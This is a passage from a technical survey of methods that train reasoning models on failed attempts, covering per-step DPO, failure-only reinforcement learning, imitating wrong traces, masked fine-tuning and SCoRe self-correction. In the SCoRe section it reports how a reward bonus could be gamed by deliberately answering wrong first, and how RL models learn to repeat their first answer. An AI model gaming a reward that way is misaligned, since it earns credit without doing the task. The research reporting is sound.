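where Aᵢ is the advantage of step i. All the weights are positive, but they are small for bad steps. With β = 0.5, the two steps of attempt 2 get weights of about 1.4 and 0.26. Seen this way, the method imitates the good steps in failed attempts as well as those in successful ones.

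The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and between 8,000 and 128,000 synthetic problems. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both the problems and their solutions. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions worked as well as ordinary SFT on twice as many problems. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to reduced memorisation, because a model can fit its own solutions more easily than a stronger model's. Per-step DPO worked as well as ordinary SFT on eight times as many problems.

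When they kept adding correct solutions to a fixed set of problems, the gains stopped, and on GSM8K the error rate eventually rose. They blamed spurious steps, which are irrelevant or wrong steps in a solution that still reaches the correct answer. A model trained on such a solution learns to produce the bad step and may not recover from it on a new problem. To test this, they inserted steps that usually led to failure into solutions with correct final answers. Training on these solutions left the model worse than the SFT model that had generated them, and per-step DPO then improved its accuracy by more than 6%.

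The method detects a bad step only through the failures that follow it. Adding 6 and 9 always leads to the right answer to the pens problem, so that step gets an advantage of +0.5. The estimates can also mislead if the starting model has memorised its training data. On an artificial path-finding task, per-step DPO cut the error sharply when it started from a lightly trained model but didn't help with an overtrained one.

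### Training on failures alone

Preference pairs always contain a success. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested what happens without any. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight attempts per problem and 1,024 problems per batch. One copy of the model learned only from its correct attempts, with a reward of +1, and another only from its incorrect attempts, with a reward of −1. They then sampled 256 attempts at each test problem to estimate pass@k:

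| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 16 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 22.2% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 50.0% |

Success-only training raised pass@1, but beyond k = 8 it almost always scored below the untrained model, and on MATH it was already behind at k = 4. Failure-only training matched or beat the untrained model at every k on these tests and on AMC23, a third competition set. The MATH results are the stronger evidence, because the 6.6-point gap on AIME 2025 at k = 256 amounts to only two problems. Entropy fell quickly under success-only training but stayed near its original level under failure-only training.

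The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long "thinking" phase. With thinking it scored 94.5% on MATH. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it without thinking, and failure-only training brought it to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO. Success-only training gave no improvement. The model already had the ability in thinking mode, so this shows that penalties can bring out an existing skill but leaves open whether they can teach a new one.

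### Why the two signals behave differently

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference using the scores that determine each token's probability. Rewarding a sampled token of probability p raises its score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. A penalty does the reverse. Suppose a solution can begin in three ways. A (probability 0.5) and B (0.3) always lead to the right answer, and C (0.2) never does.

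| Sampled beginning | Signal | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reward | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | Reward | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| C | Penalty | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

Rewarding A lowers the probability of B more than that of C, even though B is as good as A and C is wrong. Penalising C raises the probabilities of A and B in proportion to their existing values. Zhu and colleagues add that penalties stop once the model no longer makes a mistake, whereas rewards continue on problems it has mastered. They also point out that penalties barely affect tokens the model predicts with high confidence. If a comma with a predicted probability of 99% appears in a failed attempt, its probability hardly falls, because the penalty scales with 1 − p, which is only 0.01.

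The table still satisfies the identity by which rewards and penalties have the same average effect. The model samples A half the time, B three times in ten and C one time in five. At those frequencies, the rewards and the penalties each produce an average change of +0.10 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.16 for C. Rewarding A pushes B down, but rewarding B makes up for it, provided that the model samples B as often as its probability predicts.

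With eight attempts per problem, a rarer solution often doesn't appear. This affects only training on successes, because its updates depend on which of several correct solutions the batch happens to contain. The identity also fails in this experiment because Zhu and colleagues made four updates from each batch, clipped large changes in probability, and divided each attempt's total by its length. The results fit this reading. The identity concerns the average success rate, pass@1, and on that measure the two kinds of training finished within two points of each other on all three tests. They differed in pass@k at large k, which depends on how many different solutions the model can still produce.

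Training only on failures moves probability to the model's next most likely output, which may also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of such updates. Adding successes back with a weight of 0.1 avoided the decline and gave 76.6% at k = 1 and 96.7% at k = 256 on MATH. All their experiments used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics before any such training.

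### Three models and two kinds of damage

Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (December 2025), using a different set of mathematics problems. They compared each single signal with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that drops groups whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect.

Either signal alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and colleagues had used, but both together worked better. Failure-only training kept pass@32 at about DAPO's level without exceeding it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces, got worse with either signal alone and improved only with both.

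When trained only on successes, Qwen3-8B-Base made shorter and shorter attempts until it gave a final answer with no reasoning. The training reward dropped sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess. Exact policy-gradient steps can't lower the average reward if they are small enough, so the drop suggests that the actual updates were far from such steps. Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch, four times as many as Zhu and colleagues, so stale data could do more harm.

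When the model was trained only on failures, the reward fluctuated without steady progress and the model sometimes produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeatedly moving probability away from likely tokens. Each penalty shifts probability mainly to the most likely alternatives, but if these also lead to wrong answers, later penalties push them down too, until unrelated characters have a sizeable share of the probability. Failure-only training also penalises groups with no correct attempts, which Xiong and colleagues had found harmful.

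Tang and colleagues counted short sequences of tokens in the model's attempts to see what each signal encourages. Success-only training produced the largest share of sequences that had appeared in earlier correct attempts, while failure-only training produced the largest share that had never appeared before. They call these new sequences "discovery", but the measure would count gibberish as well as new ideas. A better argument for penalties is that the distilled model earned less reward on the training problems with failure-only training than with success-only training, but did better on held-out problems.

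The two studies' results agree for the model they both tested, and both studies find that penalising failed answers helps to preserve variety. Penalising failures alone seems to be enough only for models with extensive earlier training in mathematics, and only for a limited number of updates.

### How much weight failures should get

Tang and colleagues then varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the advantages of either the successes or the failures by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Training depended mainly on the ratio between the two weights, so doubling the weight of successes had much the same effect as halving that of failures, possibly because the optimiser largely cancels changes in the overall size of the updates. More weight on successes made the training reward rise faster and entropy fall. More weight on failures preserved entropy and led to longer attempts, but slowed learning.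 The best validation results came from giving successes half the weight of failures. If the identity held exactly, changing the ratio would change only the length of each step, so these experiments measure how far real training departs from it.

Changing the weights of particular tokens also affected entropy. Giving more weight to improbable tokens in successful attempts raised it, because unlikely choices that worked became more probable. Giving more weight to highly probable tokens in failed attempts also raised it, because confident choices that failed became less probable. Both changes spread probability more evenly. Entropy fell when more weight went to probable tokens in successes or improbable ones in failures.

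Their method, A3PO, builds on these results. It multiplies the advantage by

max(2 − 0.005s, 1)

at training step s, but only for the least probable 20% of tokens in each success and the most probable 20% in each failure. These tokens start with double weight and return to normal after 200 steps. The decay is there because developers usually generate attempts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Extra weight on failures widened this discrepancy, which can make training collapse.

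| Average of five reasoning benchmarks | GRPO | DAPO | Successes down-weighted | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0% | 36.3% | 37.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5% | 44.1% | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9% | 60.1% | 60.9% | 63.4% |

The third column shows scores for the weighting method of Zhu and colleagues, which beat DAPO by about one point on every model, so that part of their result does carry over. A3PO brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 53.2% on three mathematics benchmarks. Removing the extra weight from either group of tokens lowered this score by 2.4 points, removing it from both lowered it by 4.9, and keeping the weights constant instead of letting them decay lowered it by 1.4. All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because Tang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its average on the test benchmarks.

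### Which failures are worth penalising

A checker that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" treats a small slip and complete nonsense alike, but some tasks allow finer distinctions. In *From Prediction to Justification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find what a review praises or criticises and in which words. They discarded every fully correct attempt and applied reinforcement learning to the rest. The average score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.0 with this filtering and 69.1 when the model trained on all attempts. This is weaker evidence for learning from failures than it appears, because the reward gave partial credit, so an incomplete answer could still earn more than a useless one. Training on all attempts also did worse than an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B baseline, which scored 75.8, and this suggests that something else was wrong with that comparison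 run.

For mathematics, Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, produced near misses deliberately. They argue that a model soon learns to avoid obvious mistakes and gains more from wrong solutions that look right. To get these, they trained a generator with GRPO and a reversed reward:

- A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earned 1, plus bonuses for reasoning that looked good to a reward model and a language-model judge.
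- A well-formatted solution with a correct answer earned only the judge's bonus.
- A badly formatted solution earned −1. Otherwise the generator could have been "wrong" simply by leaving out the answer.

The ordinary failures mostly contained errors of logic. The generator's solutions more often applied a false fact or theorem within a coherent argument, and the reward model scored them almost as highly as correct solutions. Di and colleagues used both kinds as rejected examples for DPO, on models that had already been through reinforcement learning:

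| Average of seven benchmarks | After reinforcement learning | Then DPO with ordinary failures | Then DPO with plausible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0% | 27.4% | 28.3% |

(These are plain averages. The ones printed in the paper are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

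Penalising ordinary failures made all three models worse, while penalising plausible ones improved them by 0.3 to 0.6 points. These gains are small and uneven. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 11.0% to 14.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 39.9% to 36.4% on GPQA Diamond. Training used plain DPO, without the imitation term that Pang and colleagues had found essential, so the loss function may have caused some of the harm from ordinary failures.

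## Imitating failed attempts and recoveries from error

Developers can train a model to imitate failed attempts instead of penalising them. One argument for this is that most steps in a failed attempt are sound, so discarding the whole attempt wastes good examples. Another is that a flawless solution can't show a model how to recover from a mistake. The evidence for the two arguments is quite different.

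### Training on wrong answers alone

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, compared training on correct traces with training on incorrect ones. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, wrote traces for a large collection of mathematics problems, and the researchers sorted them by whether the final answer matched the stored one. They dropped traces longer than 8,192 tokens, took about 3,600 from each group, and fine-tuned other models on one group or both by ordinary imitation. Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows:

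| Training data | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| Correct only | 53.5% | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Incorrect only | 53.5% | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Both | 52.7% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

The general reasoning score averages MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects), the harder MMLU-Pro, and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). On this average, incorrect-only training beat correct-only training by 10 to 15 points for all five models Tian and colleagues tested.

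In one of their incorrect traces, the model has to find a car's average speed from a graph of the distance it has driven. The model misreads the scale of the vertical axis and doubles every distance, but then finds the total distance, counts the hours and divides correctly. Its answer is 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A student trained to imitate this trace therefore learns from many good steps as well as the bad one.

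Tian and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater variety of incorrect traces. They argue that correct traces follow a few standard patterns, which a model soon memorises, while more varied failures encourage more general habits. Consistent with this, the loss fell more slowly on the incorrect traces, and the model trained on them had about 36% higher entropy while reasoning and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often. But overfitting through long training can't be the whole explanation, because the gap opened early. After 5 of the 20 passes through the data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.3% on MMLU-Pro with correct traces and 44.0% with incorrect ones. The final scores were 32.7% and 53.7%, so further training on correct traces hadn't made the model worse.

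### Were the wrong answers wrong?

Tian and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the incorrect traces into nine types of error. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematical traces, or 71%, under "Evaluation System", which the prompt defines as cases where the stored answer is wrong or the checker failed to recognise a correct answer. If the labels are accurate, most of the "incorrect" mathematical data consisted of correct solutions that the checker had rejected. That would explain why both datasets taught mathematics equally well. The labels may be wrong, since a language model can misclassify a wrong answer as correct when the argument for it is fluent, but the experiment is still poor evidence about imitating real mistakes.

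Faulty marking doesn't by itself explain the large advantage on general reasoning, because a correct solution should teach the same thing whether or not the checker accepts it. The two datasets probably also differed in their problems. A trace is more likely to count as incorrect if the problem is hard, has a wrong stored answer, or has an answer that software can't easily compare. Any of these could affect what a model learns from the trace.

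A second experiment used MMLU questions for training, and Gemini put only 23% of the incorrect traces under "Evaluation System". Averaged over the five models, the lead of incorrect-only training outside its training domain fell from 12 points (trained on mathematics, tested on general reasoning) to 2 points (trained on MMLU, tested on mathematics). For the two largest models, it didn't lead. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the subject changed along with the quality of the marking, but the smaller lead is what one would expect if genuine errors contributed little.

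The advantage from mathematical training also varies widely between tests. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 20 points on MMLU-Pro, 2 points on BBH and less than 1 point on a medical exam. A broad improvement in reasoning should be more even. One possible explanation is that the model trained on correct traces failed more often to give its answer in the format MMLU-Pro requires.

### Filtering by length and difficulty

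Filtering for correct answers also changes which problems remain in the training data. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, encountered this effect while training reasoning models to write less. They cut each trace into episodes and showed a growing number of them to a model that normally answers without long reasoning. They used the shortest portion that let this model solve the problem as the training example. If the model needed no help, they used a direct answer, and if it never succeeded, they kept the whole trace.

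A model trained on all 1,000 examples, including those with wrong answers, scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Training on only the 421 examples with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues point out that the full set varied far more in length, with a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens compared with 8,300 for the correct-only set. The filter had mostly removed long traces on hard problems, so the model trained on the correct-only set had few examples of extended work.

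This is a plausible account of how filtering can do harm, but the evidence for it is weak. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large. Each test has 30 problems, so the differences amount to two and six answers. The comparison appears to use Qwen3-4B-Thinking. With that model, Fan and colleagues' full method averaged 32.7% on HMMT 2025 over 16 attempts per problem, no better than the filtered version's 33.3%.

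### Learning from another model's failures

A wrong trace may be useful mainly because a capable model wrote it. In *Shape of Thought*, a 2025 paper on training with incorrect reasoning traces, small models learned more from stronger models' wrong solutions than from human-written solutions. One suggested reason is that the generated text is closer to what the small models would write themselves. In support of this, results also improved when a language model paraphrased the human solutions. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares 22,222 correct with 25,778 incorrect long traces and finds that training on the incorrect ones alone gives most of the gain, in mathematics and other domains. On this view, the student learns a way of working, such as reasoning at length, which a teacher's failures demonstrate almost as well as its successes. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*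 (2026) also finds that extra correct attempts help about as much as incorrect ones, which a later section discusses.

A model that trains on its own attempts has no better teacher to learn from. Under the earlier rule for weighting attempts, (b − a)∇p, the average update is zero if successes and failures both get a weight of 1. If the model imitates only its failures, the update is −∇p, which lowers the success rate. These results assume fresh samples and exact averages, but they show why findings about a teacher's failures don't carry over to STaR. In self-training, failures become useful examples only if something separates their good steps from their bad ones, as the per-step weights of Setlur and colleagues do.

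### Weighting examples by progress

Tian and colleagues' own remedy, Gain-based Loss Weighting (GLOW), doesn't try to separate good steps from bad. It trains on correct and incorrect traces together and gives more weight to examples on which the model is making little progress. Let Δ be the fall in an example's loss from one pass through the data to the next. Its weight is then

w = α(1 − σ(βΔ))

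where α and β are constants and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Every weight is 1 in the first pass. After that, with α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss has fallen by 0.1 gets 0.23.

The formula doesn't use the checker's verdict, but it tends to give more weight to incorrect traces because their loss falls more slowly. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, incorrect traces made up as much as 75–80% of the most heavily weighted examples early in training. Loss can also fall slowly because an example is too noisy to learn or because the model already knows it. In the second case, the loss is small and extra weight makes little difference.

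GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.7 in general reasoning compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of correct and incorrect mathematical traces. Adding the incorrect traces to the correct ones had already raised general reasoning by 14 points, so most of the improvement over filtered data came from dropping the filter. GLOW also provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After the same GRPO training on GSM8K, the model trained with GLOW scored 76.5% on MMLU, while the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning scored 72.8%.

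### Why perfect solutions don't teach backtracking

A solution may leave out something the model needs even if every step is sound. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove this in a simplified setting where reasoning is a search through a maze. A one-way path leads from the entrance to a fork with W branches. Each branch contains a chain of K "diamonds". A diamond is a pair of points joined by L parallel edges, and a single edge leads from each diamond to the next. The last diamond in each branch leads to a dead end, and one of the W dead ends is the target.

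The policy chooses each edge using only the edge it has just travelled and the direction of travel. It doesn't use the target, so it can't pick the right branch in advance and has to search. Before fine-tuning, it chooses with equal probability among all the edges at its current point, including the one it arrived by.

Suppose SFT then uses only shortest paths from the entrance to the targets. Every move in these paths goes forward, so training pushes the probability of continuing forward towards 1. The probabilities for travelling backwards have separate parameters, and the paths never show a return from a dead end, so SFT leaves those parameters at their pretrained values.

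With L = 5 and K = 3, this makes a wrong branch very hard to leave. To move back past one diamond, the policy must first take one of the five edges across it instead of turning round (probability 5/6), then take the single edge to the previous diamond instead of one of the five that lead forward again (probability 1/6). If it turns round at any point, its new tendency to go forward returns it to the dead end. The chance of getting past all three diamonds in one try is (5/36)³, or about 1 in 373. Each further diamond multiplies the expected number of tries by (L + 1)²/L, here 7.2. Wei and Kim put the total search time on the order of W × Lᴷ steps, which is exponential in the length of a branch.

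For reinforcement learning, the reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. An attempt ends only at the target, so every attempt eventually succeeds and only its length affects its reward. A policy that enters a wrong branch must come back before it can finish, and taking longer to do so lowers its reward.

At first the training signal for backward travel is ambiguous. Near a dead end, the policy has probably just visited the wrong target, so it should keep going back. In the middle of a branch, it may be facing backwards only because of a random turn on the way in, and the update there can initially point the wrong way. But going forward is always the better choice when facing forward, so training makes random turns rare. After that, facing backwards nearly always means that the policy is returning from a dead end, and training strengthens its tendency to continue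 back to the fork.

The trained policy needs on the order of W × K steps. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 diamonds and L = 5, the average settled at 900 steps. A policy with the probabilities learned from perfect paths would need about seven trillion tries on average to leave a single wrong branch of that length. Much of this difference disappears if separate software prevents the policy from travelling the same edge twice in the same direction, because the policy trained on perfect paths then needs on the order of W × K × L steps.

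Ordinary imitation can also teach the efficient search if the examples contain it. Wei and Kim prove that a pretrained policy fine-tuned on traces from the policy trained with reinforcement learning also needs only about W × K steps. These traces include wrong branches and quick returns from them, so SFT now includes examples of what to do when the policy faces backwards. The policy had therefore lacked this skill because of the data, not the imitation loss.

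Wei and Kim assume perfect shortest paths, so their theorem doesn't show that filtered behaviour cloning fails to teach backtracking. A model's own successful attempts can contain wrong turns followed by recoveries. If the checker in the maze tested only whether an attempt reached the target, it would accept every attempt, and imitating them all would give an average update of zero. But if it also imposed a time limit, it would keep the attempts that happened to return quickly, and imitation would make quick returns more likely. Filtering can therefore teach recovery when the sampled successes include it, but not when the examples are polished solutions or the model never recovers from its mistakes.

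### Removing the loss on wrong steps

Imitating a recovery can also teach the model to make the original mistake. Suppose an attempt at the pens problem calculates 24 − 9 = 14, notices that 14 + 9 is only 23, and changes the answer to 15. The checker accepts the attempt, and fine-tuning on it makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by masking the wrong step, leaving it in the text but omitting its tokens from the loss, so the model learns what to write after the mistake without learning to make it.

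Slinko and colleagues applied this to programming agents, whose attempts consist of dozens of actions such as reading files, editing code and running tests. Another research project had collected about 25,000 attempts, 61% of which were unsuccessful. From these, they took 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures. A critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled every step of the failures as good, unnecessary or harmful, at a total cost of $660. Harmful steps got a weight of 0 in the loss, and all other steps got a weight of 1.

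In its blog post *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, JetBrains Research explains why it chose masking over two alternatives. Cutting an attempt off at its first mistake would lose any later recovery, and deleting the mistakes would produce a sequence of events that never happened. *Steer, Don't Tell*, a 2026 paper, describes another approach, in which the system diagnoses a failed attempt, keeps its opening, generates a new continuation and trains on the result if a checker accepts it.

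Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and tested it seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failures | 27.7% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes and failures, both masked | 29.4% |
| Failures, masked | 29.7% |
| Successes | 30.9% |
| Successes, plus masked failures | 32.2% |

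Training on failures alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained model, presumably because the student learned how a stronger model uses its tools. Adding unmasked failures to the successes made the result worse, while adding masked ones improved it by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). At least some failures can therefore be useful in addition to the successes, but the gain is small. Changing only the random seed can shift the result by 1.1 points, and the masked mixture contained twice as many attempts as the successes alone. The share of issues solved at least once in seven attempts was 45.8% with or without the masked failures.

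The critic may have limited the gain. On 444 steps the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, so most mistakes probably stayed in the loss. About 40% of the steps it flagged weren't harmful, which may be why applying the mask to successful attempts as well reduced the score to 29.4%. The critic compared each step with an imagined shortest solution, so it could easily flag exploration that helped an attempt succeed.

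### Joining wrong attempts to a right one

If the sampled attempts contain few recoveries, developers can build artificial ones. TrajFusion, a method from *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026), places one or more wrong attempts before a correct attempt at the same problem and adds a short phrase after each wrong one to indicate that it needs rethinking. The combined text becomes a single training example.

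Deng and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per problem from a teacher model. The number of wrong attempts in each training example is α × r × u, converted to a whole number and capped at a fixed maximum, where r is the share of attempts that failed and u is the number of different wrong answers. If 8 of 16 attempts fail with four different answers and α is 1, the example contains two wrong attempts. They start with the most common wrong answers and choose the shortest attempt that gives each one. They keep only the correct solution for a problem with no failures, as in ordinary filtering, and drop any problem with no successes.

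The comparison with filtering used the same problems and the same correct solutions:

| Average of six mathematics benchmarks | Correct solutions only | TrajFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 15,000 examples | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 100,000 examples | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, 15,000 examples | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, 100,000 examples | 50.2% | 52.3% |

Llama did better when the wrong attempts in its training examples varied. It reached 43.2% on MATH when they gave different answers and 40.7% when they all gave the most common wrong answer, with the same average number of wrong attempts per example. Raising the maximum number of wrong attempts from one to four helped, but raising it to six didn't help further.

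Unlike Slinko and colleagues, Deng and colleagues leave the wrong attempts in the loss, so their model also learns to write them. The teacher wrote the correct solution without seeing the failed attempts placed before it, so the examples demonstrate starting again more than finding and repairing a mistake. The examples also contain more text than the filtered solutions, and the trained models initially wrote longer answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training text and the extra computation at test time.

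### Training the model to correct itself

A constructed recovery still responds to mistakes that somebody chose in advance. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can be a problem. The model answers a question, receives a general instruction to look for possible errors, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right.

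They first tried filtered imitation with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A version of STaR sampled pairs of answers and kept those in which a wrong first answer led to a right second one. A second version also kept pairs with two right answers. A third method, Pair-SFT, joined wrong and right answers that the model had produced separately. Their own method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), used reinforcement learning instead. The results on 500 MATH problems were:

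| Method | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR, corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, plus two right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A filter that keeps only successful corrections leaves no examples of keeping a right answer, and the trained model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding pairs with two right answers largely fixed this, but the model also corrected fewer wrong answers. When Kumar and colleagues added such pairs to the Pair-SFT training data, the model's second answer never changed whether it was right.

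One of the two causes they identify is that the training data contain an older model's mistakes. As Pair-SFT continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, in programming, the model trained with Pair-SFT repaired another model's faulty programs almost as well as the one trained with SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%), but its own second attempts were worse than its first. Training on fresh samples from the current model addresses this mismatch.

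The other cause also affects reinforcement learning, so filtering is not the only obstacle to learning self-correction. A model can earn a high reward by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues saw models trained with standard reinforcement learning do this, even with fresh samples and a reward only for the second answer.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and strongly penalises any change in the first, so the model can improve only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

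total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. In principle the model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. It didn't learn to do this on MATH, since the accuracy of its first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

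Before training, the model's second answers scored 11.2 points lower than its first; after training, they scored 4.4 points higher. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. On HumanEval, however, the share of problems that the model corrected on its second answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

Both stages contributed to second-answer accuracy on MATH. Removing the first stage lowered it from 64.4% to 61.4%, and removing the bonus lowered it to 62.6%. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage lowered it to 58.4%, even though the model had completed the first stage.

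## Problems the model never solves

Filtered behaviour cloning drops a problem from the training set if every attempt at it fails, even if the model could learn a lot from it. Most methods that use failed attempts, including preference pairs and TrajFusion, still need a successful attempt at the same problem.

### Why easy problems dominate

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. In eight attempts, it has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.5⁸) of solving the first at least once and a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of solving the second. The imbalance is even greater among the kept solutions, since with a hundred problems of each kind, the filter keeps about 400 solutions to the easier ones and 8 to the harder ones. A cap on successes per problem, as in ReST-EM, reduces this imbalance but can't supply solutions to problems the model failed on every attempt.

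*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the imbalance in MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset built by sampling solutions to the MATH training problems and keeping the correct ones. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels contains the most problems, but it supplied only 10.5% of the kept solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had no new solution in the dataset.

GRPO has the same weakness, since a group with no successes leaves the model unchanged. The weakness therefore comes from relying on the model's own samples, with or without a filter. Groups with no successes are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used training set, and the model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

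A model can fail every attempt at a problem it is able to solve. With a 0.5% success rate, it fails 128 times in a row more than half the time. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski et al., 2026) collected 1,000 problems that a 32-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times, and the model solved 19% of them when given 128 more attempts at each. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical paper on RLVR with unreliable checkers, shows that a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero. But language models give every token some probability, so in practice the obstacle is the number of attempts needed. At a success rate of one in a million, a model needs about 2.3 million attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

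### Showing the model the answer

STaR's basic loop stops improving once the model solves no new training problems. Zelikman and colleagues added rationalisation to get past this point. After a failed attempt, the model sees the problem again with the correct answer as a hint and writes a new trace. For the pens problem, "(15)" would follow the question. If the trace ends in 15, STaR stores it with the original question, without the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. (Self-distillation, the subject of a later section, also shows the model extra information but trains on its token probabilities.)

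Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, a difference of about eight test problems, and the model trained with rationalisation had 12 more rounds of training. The difference in the amount of new data partly explains the contrast. On CommonsenseQA, the hint produced usable traces for 8.5% of the training questions, or about two in five of those the model had failed. On GSM8K, it did so for only 1.2%, fewer than one in fifty of the failures. Justifying a given option in a sentence is easier than finding a series of calculations that ends in a given number.

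Hints had the clearest effect on addition, where the model wrote out each column and carry. Without hints, it remained poor at n-digit sums until it was good at sums with n − 1 digits. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, though not equally well, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. The hinted version also started with more fine-tuning steps, which may account for part of its speed. Without the hints, that many steps would have caused overfitting to one-digit sums.

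A model that writes a trace towards a known answer may justify that answer without deriving it. A model told that the answer to the pens problem is 15 could easily write 6 + 9 = 15. One of Zelikman and colleagues' examples asks where to put grapes just before checking out of a shop. The model restates the question and then asserts that a grocery cart "makes the most sense", a sentence that would fit any of the options. Wrong working nearly always led to a wrong answer when the model worked unaided. It did so less reliably when the model had seen the hint, presumably because the model could copy the answer.

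In theory, knowing the answer could replace a great deal of sampling. Rationalisation would produce the same data as filtering unlimited unaided attempts if the hint made the model sample exactly from its own distribution over traces that reach the correct answer. But a model that has seen the answer may write traces it would almost never produce by itself, and STaR doesn't correct for the difference.

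### More attempts at hard problems

Tong and colleagues avoided hints and spent more computation instead. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that failed, and kept sampling until the problem had enough correct solutions. One version, Uniform, aims for 40 solutions to every problem. The other, Prop2Diff, aims for a number proportional to the difficulty, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model specialised in mathematics, wrote all the solutions. The comparison with equal sampling used about 590,000 examples for each method:

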